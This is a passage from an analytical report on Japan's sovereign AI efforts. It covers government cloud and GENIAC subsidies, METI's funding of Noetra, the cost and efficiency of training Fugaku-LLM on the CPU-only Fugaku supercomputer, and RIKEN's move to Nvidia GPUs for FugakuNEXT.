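METI's policy called for the government to buy the cloud technology it had supported, and SAKURA has since won a place on the Government Cloud, the set of services ministries run their systems on. The Digital Agency, which manages it, chose SAKURA Cloud in November 2023 on the condition that it meet all 305 technical requirements by March 2026. SAKURA announced its final selection that month (SAKURA internet (2026)). SAKURA Cloud is the only Japanese-developed service on the Government Cloud.

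The agency's first use of it is a trial of Japanese language models. Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a pilot of AI tools for 180,000 government employees. The agency planned to test models from five Japanese companies and to run three of the models on SAKURA Cloud: NTT Data's tsuzumi 2, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and Preferred Networks' PLaMo 2.0 Prime. It scheduled the tests for September to November 2026. Officials see answers from different models without knowing which model produced each one, and pick the answer they prefer. The comparison includes models the government already uses.

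The results will inform what the agency buys from next fiscal year. Blind comparison is sensible because officials cannot favour a model for being Japanese. But they may prefer a fluent answer to a correct one, particularly on questions they cannot easily check. The agency says it will also judge reliability and cost. Its other aim, to create steady demand for domestic AI, could conflict with choosing the best model if a foreign one does better.

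### GENIAC: paying for developers' computing time

The cloud awards reduce what suppliers pay for GPUs, while GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge) helps the developers who rent them. METI runs GENIAC with NEDO. The programme supported ten projects in its first round, from February to August 2024, 20 in a second round that began in October 2024, and 24 in a third round in 2025. A fourth round followed.

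One of the first-round projects was LLM-jp's model with about 172 billion parameters, which NII began training on Google's cloud. METI was paying for time on an American cloud while subsidising Japanese clouds to reduce the country's dependence on American ones. Timing explains much of this, because METI approved its largest cloud awards in April and May 2024, after the first round had begun. The companies still had to buy and install the machines, so developers who waited for Japanese GPUs would have lost months.

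Domestic suppliers have since won some of this work. Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup in the fourth round, chose SAKURA's GPU service for its project, according to Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project*. If those GPUs are among the ones METI subsidised, the ministry is helping to pay for the same hardware twice, first when SAKURA buys it and again when Sakana rents it. This is not necessarily wasteful, because subsidising supply does not guarantee customers, as SAKURA's surplus in 2025 showed, and GENIAC gives some developers the money to rent GPUs. But it makes the full public cost of a model harder to see, because METI counts the two payments under different programmes.

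GENIAC also spreads its money over many developers. This lets METI back several approaches, from general language models to specialised ones, but limits how much computing each project can have. With Noetra, by contrast, METI has put most of its money behind a single developer.

### Noetra

On 30 June 2026 METI chose Noetra to develop a Japanese foundation model for "physical AI", AI that controls robots and other machines. *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that the ministry will provide 387.3 billion yen in the first year. That is three times the total of the cloud awards in the table. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that support could reach 1 trillion yen (6.2 billion dollars) over five years, with later payments depending on progress. METI says it wants to catch up with the United States and China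 and make the model widely available to Japanese companies.

SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda are Noetra's core members. In all, 44 companies and organisations have invested, and NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) lists 42 of them. They include the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, Japan's three largest banks, three steelmakers, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. Toyota and NTT are not among the 42. AIST is supporting the project. The core members, Preferred Networks and AIST are sending engineers to work on it.

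The manufacturers can provide Noetra with data as well as money. A language model can learn from text on the web, but far less public data exists on how a robot arm grips a part or how a machine tool wears. Noetra plans to improve its models each year with data from manufacturers and other companies. If its investors share such data, Noetra will have training material that American and Chinese developers cannot easily collect. But some of the investors compete with one another and may be reluctant to share records containing their most valuable know-how.

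Noetra's plan has three stages:

- From fiscal 2026, it will build a reasoning model that understands Japanese and follows instructions. The first release could come by March 2027.
- By fiscal 2028, it plans a model that handles text, images, video and audio together.
- For fiscal 2030, it is aiming for a model that understands space and the physical properties of objects well enough to work in real surroundings.

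Only the last stage fully matches METI's purpose in choosing Noetra. The first stage puts Noetra in direct competition with existing language models, including LLM-jp's open ones.

Noetra will start on computers run by providers based in Japan. It then plans its own site with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, more than four times as many as ABCI 3.0. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*, puts the site's power capacity at 140 megawatts, compared with 6 at ABCI's building. Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, is a likely partner for the infrastructure, according to Tu (2026), in *SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone*.

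SoftBank helped found Noetra, is supplying engineers and has promised to provide AI infrastructure. Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, also came from SoftBank. If Noetra rents SoftBank's GPUs, part of METI's new subsidy will go to a shareholder whose machines METI has already helped to buy. Noetra may have good reason to use SoftBank, since few other companies in Japan could supply that much computing at short notice. METI should still check the prices Noetra pays and decide independently whether it has made enough progress for the next payment.

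Tamba has called the venture a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*). The construction schedule is slow for a project that urgent. Noetra plans to start building in April 2027 and to begin operations in June 2028, about two years after METI chose it. Noetra will then have at most ten months to use the new machine for the model due in fiscal 2028, and will have to do most of the earlier work on rented GPUs.

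## Whether a CPU supercomputer suits sovereign AI

When Japanese universities and companies set out to train their own large language models in 2023, the best reason to use Fugaku was that it was already running. That reason weakened as Japan installed more GPUs. RIKEN has since bought GPUs for its own AI work and will also use GPUs in Fugaku's successor.

### The case for Fugaku in 2023

The GPU shortage also affected Japan's public machines. In October 2023, the Fugaku project gave MEXT an overview of other Japanese efforts. It listed 480 A100 GPUs on ABCI for LLM-jp, for 60 days. The 13,824 nodes used for Fugaku-LLM had about the same peak half-precision performance as 600 A100s. The full Fugaku system had a peak of 2.15 exaflops, compared with 0.85 for ABCI at the time.

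Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN centre that houses Fugaku, told Data Center Dynamics that Fugaku was still "a very fast AI machine" by global standards. But he said it was slower at AI than the 25,000 A100s that Morgan Stanley estimated OpenAI was using for its next model. In his view, effective foundation models needed several exaflops at low precision.

Fugaku was also already paid for. In July 2023 slides published by Japan's Ministry of Finance, RIKEN put its cost at 110 billion yen and the price of equivalent commercial computing at about 300 billion. But training a language model on Fugaku takes nodes away from other users' research, and some simulations need nearly all of them. *The First Star-by-star N-body/Hydrodynamics Simulation of Our Galaxy* (2025) reports runs on up to 152,064 nodes, about 95 percent of the machine. Early in the pandemic, researchers used Fugaku to work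 out how droplets spread COVID-19 indoors, as described in *Digital transformation of droplet/aerosol infection risk assessment realized on "Fugaku"* (2021).

Other users could spare the nodes for Fugaku-LLM, but larger models would have been another matter. The project's slides for MEXT estimate how long the whole of Fugaku would need to match OpenAI's models if it ran at a quarter of its peak:

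- about 13 days for GPT-3, from 2020
- about 128 days for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT
- about 1,300 days, or three and a half years, for GPT-4.

The last two rest on guesses about how much computation OpenAI had used. Even so, they show that Fugaku could not have produced a rival to the leading models of 2023 without shutting out Japan's scientists for months or years.

### Why training ran slowly

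According to Fujitsu (2020), RIKEN proposed in 2013 that Fugaku have both CPUs and accelerators, which are processors that speed up particular kinds of arithmetic. RIKEN dropped its plan to develop its own accelerator in 2014 because it would have cost too much without a wider market. It then considered GPUs, but nobody could say when fast enough ones would be available, and waiting might have delayed the project. RIKEN therefore settled on a CPU-only design because of cost and timing, not because anyone had concluded that CPUs were better for AI.

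In an interview from Fujitsu (2023), the company's research director Kenichi Kobayashi said that Fugaku's designers had not expected anyone to train language models on it. Before the project began, such training used only 10 percent of the machine's capability. At that rate, Kobayashi said, 30,000 nodes would need about 150 days to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. The project's goal was to reach 50 percent and cut the time to about 30 days.

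By September 2023 the team had reached 25 percent of theoretical peak, according to its slides for MEXT. That was a large improvement in four months, but software cannot raise the peak itself. The slides list peak half-precision speeds of 13.5 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) for the A64FX and 1,979 for Nvidia's H100 GPU. Nvidia's figure assumes that the chip can skip some multiplications by zero, which ordinary training does not allow. Without that assumption, the H100's peak is about 990 teraflops, still more than 70 times the A64FX's. The team called the gap overwhelming and said it was directly reflected in actual deep-learning speed.

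The A64FX's very fast memory helps less with large matrix products than with simulation. A processor can reuse each number in these products many times after loading it, so its arithmetic units usually limit the speed.

### Fugaku-LLM's nodes measured in GPUs

*Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), which uses Fugaku-LLM as its example of how to build such a model, cites the 13,824 nodes as evidence of enormous computing resources. Converting them into GPUs gives a more modest picture. Dividing Fugaku's half-precision peak by its number of nodes gives

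2.15 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 158,976 ≈ 13.5 × 10¹² operations per second,

or 13.5 teraflops per node. The nodes used for Fugaku-LLM therefore had a combined peak of about 187 petaflops. ABCI 3.0 has 6,220 petaflops from 6,128 H200 GPUs, or about 1.015 per GPU, so the equivalent number of H200s is

187 ÷ 1.015 ≈ 184.

That is 23 of ABCI's 766 nodes.

Training Fugaku-LLM took about 3 × 10²² operations. Large training runs on GPUs can reach around 40 percent of peak. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), for example, reports 113 to 126 teraflops per A100, out of a possible 312, on 2,240 to 3,360 GPUs. At 40 percent, all of ABCI 3.0 would need

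(3 × 10²²) ÷ (0.4 × 6.22 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 12,000 seconds,

or a little over three hours.

In practice it would take longer, because a 13-billion-parameter model is too small to use 6,128 GPUs efficiently. Running it on 23 nodes is more realistic and would take four to five days at the same efficiency.

The time on Fugaku is harder to estimate because the team has not said which precision the final run used. The project's slides calculate Fugaku's peak in FP32, a 32-bit format that runs at half the speed of FP16. The run would have taken about 15 days at 25 percent of that peak, or about a week at 25 percent of the FP16 peak. If most of the arithmetic was in FP32, the nodes were equivalent to only about 92 H200s.

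Test results can make the two machines look much closer than this. On HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision test, ABCI 3.0 reached 2.36 exaflops and Fugaku 2.00 in the June 2025 list, as shown in *The Convergence of HPC, AI, and Quantum* (Matsuoka, 2025). Fugaku's result is 93 percent of its half-precision peak. HPL-MxP solves one huge system of equations, which lets a well-tuned machine spend nearly all its time on large matrix products. Training a language model involves more varied work and constant communication, and Fugaku used its processors much less efficiently there.

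By the same calculation, the training would cost about 8.4 million yen at ABCI's standard price. Running 9 percent of Fugaku for 15 days would account for about 49 million yen of its operating costs, nearly six times as much, even without counting the hardware, which is already paid for. ABCI's price may not cover its full costs either, so the true ratio could be smaller, but GPUs would have been cheaper if they had been available.

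GPUs were often unavailable in 2023, but ABCI 3.0 opened only six months after the release of Fugaku-LLM. Affordable GPU time is still scarce, but Fugaku would be a poor substitute for it today. Training the smaller LLM-jp-4 model would take nearly four weeks on all of Fugaku at 25 percent of its FP32 peak, and less than three days on all of ABCI at 40 percent.

### What engineers can reuse

Kobayashi said the aim was to create an environment for developing language models, not to build another ChatGPT. By that standard, a slow run could still have been worthwhile if it taught people skills they could use elsewhere, including on Fugaku's successor. Rio Yokota and his partners expressed that hope in Tokyo Tech's announcement.

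Some of the team's skills should carry over to any large machine, including splitting a model across thousands of nodes, finding the causes of delays and preparing Japanese training text. Yokota's work for LLM-jp is one example. Other parts of the work are specific to Fugaku. The team tuned its communication software for Tofu's six-dimensional grid, while FugakuNEXT's planned network is a fat tree, in which layers of switches connect the nodes.

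The matrix routines may remain useful on Fujitsu's later processors. Tom's Hardware's *Fujitsu uses Fugaku supercomputer to train LLM* linked the release to MONAKA, the company's next Arm-based CPU for data centres. Matsuoka's slides describe MONAKA as a 2-nanometre chip due in 2026 or 2027. MONAKA-X, the version for FugakuNEXT, is due in 2029. RIKEN requires it to run existing Fugaku programs without recompiling them, so software from the Fugaku-LLM project should at least run. But MONAKA-X will also have a new unit for multiplying matrices, and routines written for the A64FX will not use it until someone rewrites them.

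Anyone who trains models on a less common processor also has to keep its software up to date. Developers usually write new types of model and faster methods for Nvidia GPUs first, and each one may have to be ported. Porting builds expertise, but it takes time that the same engineers could spend on data or on the model itself.

### RIKEN turns to GPUs

RIKEN chose to combine Fujitsu CPUs with Nvidia GPUs in FugakuNEXT. RIKEN's *Basic Design Technical Report for the New Flagship System "FugakuNEXT"* (2026) gives mainly practical reasons. Users need established programming tools, and they need to start adapting their programs years before the machine opens, which is possible only if similar hardware is already on sale. GPUs have also already been used in large supercomputers. A new Japanese accelerator would have met none of these conditions.

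Masaaki Kondo, who heads the development division, presented the minimum specification in Kondo (2025), in *理化学研究所、富士通およびNVIDIAとの国際連携による「富岳NEXT」開発体制を始動*. All the speeds below are theoretical peaks.

| | Fugaku | FugakuNEXT's CPUs | FugakuNEXT's GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (exaflops) | 0.537 | 0.048 | 2.6 |
| FP16 or BF16 matrix arithmetic (exaflops) | 2.15 | 1.5 | 150 |
| FP8 matrix arithmetic (exaflops) | – | 3 | 300 |
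| Memory bandwidth (petabytes per second) | 163 | 7 | 800 |

The CPUs supply about 1 percent of the 16-bit performance, but each MONAKA-X would still be about 16 times as fast as an A64FX. The machine needs at least 3,400 nodes, and the planned node has two CPUs and four GPUs, which works out to about 220 teraflops per CPU.

FugakuNEXT's CPUs would have less than a tenth of Fugaku's FP64 peak and about 4 percent of its memory bandwidth. Old Fugaku programs will run on them, but a simulation that now uses most of Fugaku will be slower unless its developers move it to the GPUs. RIKEN is therefore asking scientists to port their code from CPUs to GPUs, the reverse of what the Fugaku-LLM team did. Matsuoka lists modernising scientific software as the project's second priority and says Japan has lagged in this area.

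RIKEN also expects to run simulations on hardware built for AI. One method, the Ozaki scheme, splits each high-precision number into several low-precision pieces, multiplies the pieces separately and combines the results. This takes many more operations, but GPUs do low-precision operations so quickly that the method may still save time. Matsuoka estimates that 200 exaops of 8-bit integer arithmetic could do the work of 10 exaflops at FP64. If that holds for real programs, the needs of AI and simulation will conflict less than they did when RIKEN designed Fugaku.

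FugakuNEXT is due to start operating around 2030. By May 2026 RIKEN had settled its main CPU specifications but not those of its GPUs. It planned to choose a type of GPU memory by the end of 2026, the balance of the GPUs' arithmetic by mid-2027 and both main networks by December 2027. Deciding late lets RIKEN use newer technology but ties the design to Nvidia's product schedule. In 2025 Tom's Hardware put the development budget at more than 110 billion yen (740 million dollars), which is less than a third of what METI is giving Noetra in its first year.

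RIKEN already offers its researchers GPUs through RIKYU, a computer for AI in science with 400 nodes, each with four Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. It had begun operating by July 2026, according to the Russian site ServerNews, and INTERNET Watch's *新スパコン「理究」が本格稼働へ。「ROQUO」で量子HPC連携も加速* (2026) announced its move to full operation that October. Researchers can use it to develop open foundation models and to study biology and materials. It reaches 15.5 exaflops at FP8 but only 59.6 petaflops at FP64, so it complements Fugaku without replacing it for large simulations. RIKYU and the smaller ROQUO, a machine for work with quantum computers, also serve as testbeds for FugakuNEXT software.

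RIKYU fits a strategy that Matsuoka described to Data Center Dynamics. National supercomputers take five to ten years to develop, and commercial cloud providers can go through several generations of hardware in that time. He wanted to keep building a flagship once or twice a decade but add cheaper commercial systems in between. For training AI models, the more important lesson from Fugaku seems to be that even a national machine with excellent AI hardware could be out of date before it opened if its designers had to choose every part years ahead.

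### "Made with Japan"

RIKEN (2025) describes FugakuNEXT as "Made with Japan" and says it will ensure "national sovereignty in advanced AI technologies and computing platforms". Whether it will do so depends on what Japan needs to control.

One view is that a country needs to control the site, the data and the finished models. ABCI and LLM-jp largely meet this standard despite their American GPUs. Japanese institutions decide who uses the computers and publish the training data, and no foreign supplier can withdraw the models. GPUs that Japan already owns would keep working if Nvidia stopped selling it new ones, whereas a foreign cloud provider could end its service at once. Control of a site still depends on good security, whoever designed the chips, as the intrusion of November 2026 showed.

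On a stricter view, a country also needs control of the chip, since it will have to replace its computers every few years. Fugaku comes much closer to this standard than any of Japan's GPU machines. FugakuNEXT would be a step back, because Nvidia will design the processors that do about 99 percent of its AI arithmetic. Nvidia also owns NVLink, the technology that will connect its GPUs to Fujitsu's CPUs. RIKEN is trying to limit this dependence by favouring open standards and releasing its own software as open source. This would make it easier to change suppliers for a later machine, but it would not provide an alternative GPU.

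RIKEN argues that Japan can gain influence by making something others need. Matsuoka (2025), in *RIKEN launches international initiative with Fujitsu and NVIDIA for "FugakuNEXT" development*, calls this "strategic indispensability". His first priority for the project is for Fujitsu to build a profitable CPU business, selling MONAKA chips alongside GPUs to large data centres. He listed building FugakuNEXT itself last, with a question mark and a smiley.

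Fujitsu's MONAKA CPU has to compete with Nvidia's CPUs. RIKYU uses Nvidia's Grace CPUs, and Noetra plans to install 13,750 of the newer Vera CPUs with its Rubin GPUs, according to James. ABCI 3.0 uses Intel CPUs. If Japan's own AI machines don't need a Japanese CPU, foreign data centres are unlikely to need one unless MONAKA is clearly better or cheaper. Fujitsu is counting on low power consumption and security features to win customers.

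MONAKA-X could still be useful as a fallback. If Nvidia could not deliver GPUs for FugakuNEXT and RIKEN built the machine with only its planned CPUs, it would have about a quarter of ABCI 3.0's peak half-precision performance. At 25 percent efficiency, which nobody has yet shown on MONAKA-X, it could repeat the training of Fugaku-LLM in about a day and that of the smaller LLM-jp-4 model in less than three weeks. Japan would be far behind the leading developers but could continue to train useful models.

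That fallback would also need a factory to make the chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactured the A64FX and makes Nvidia's GPUs, so an interruption there could cut off both Japanese- and American-designed chips. MONAKA-X will need a more advanced process, which RIKEN lists as 1.4 nanometres. Rapidus, a chipmaker with Japanese government funding, is trying to bring such manufacturing to Hokkaido. If Rapidus succeeds and Fujitsu uses its factory, Japan could both design and make FugakuNEXT's CPUs, but would still have to import the GPUs.
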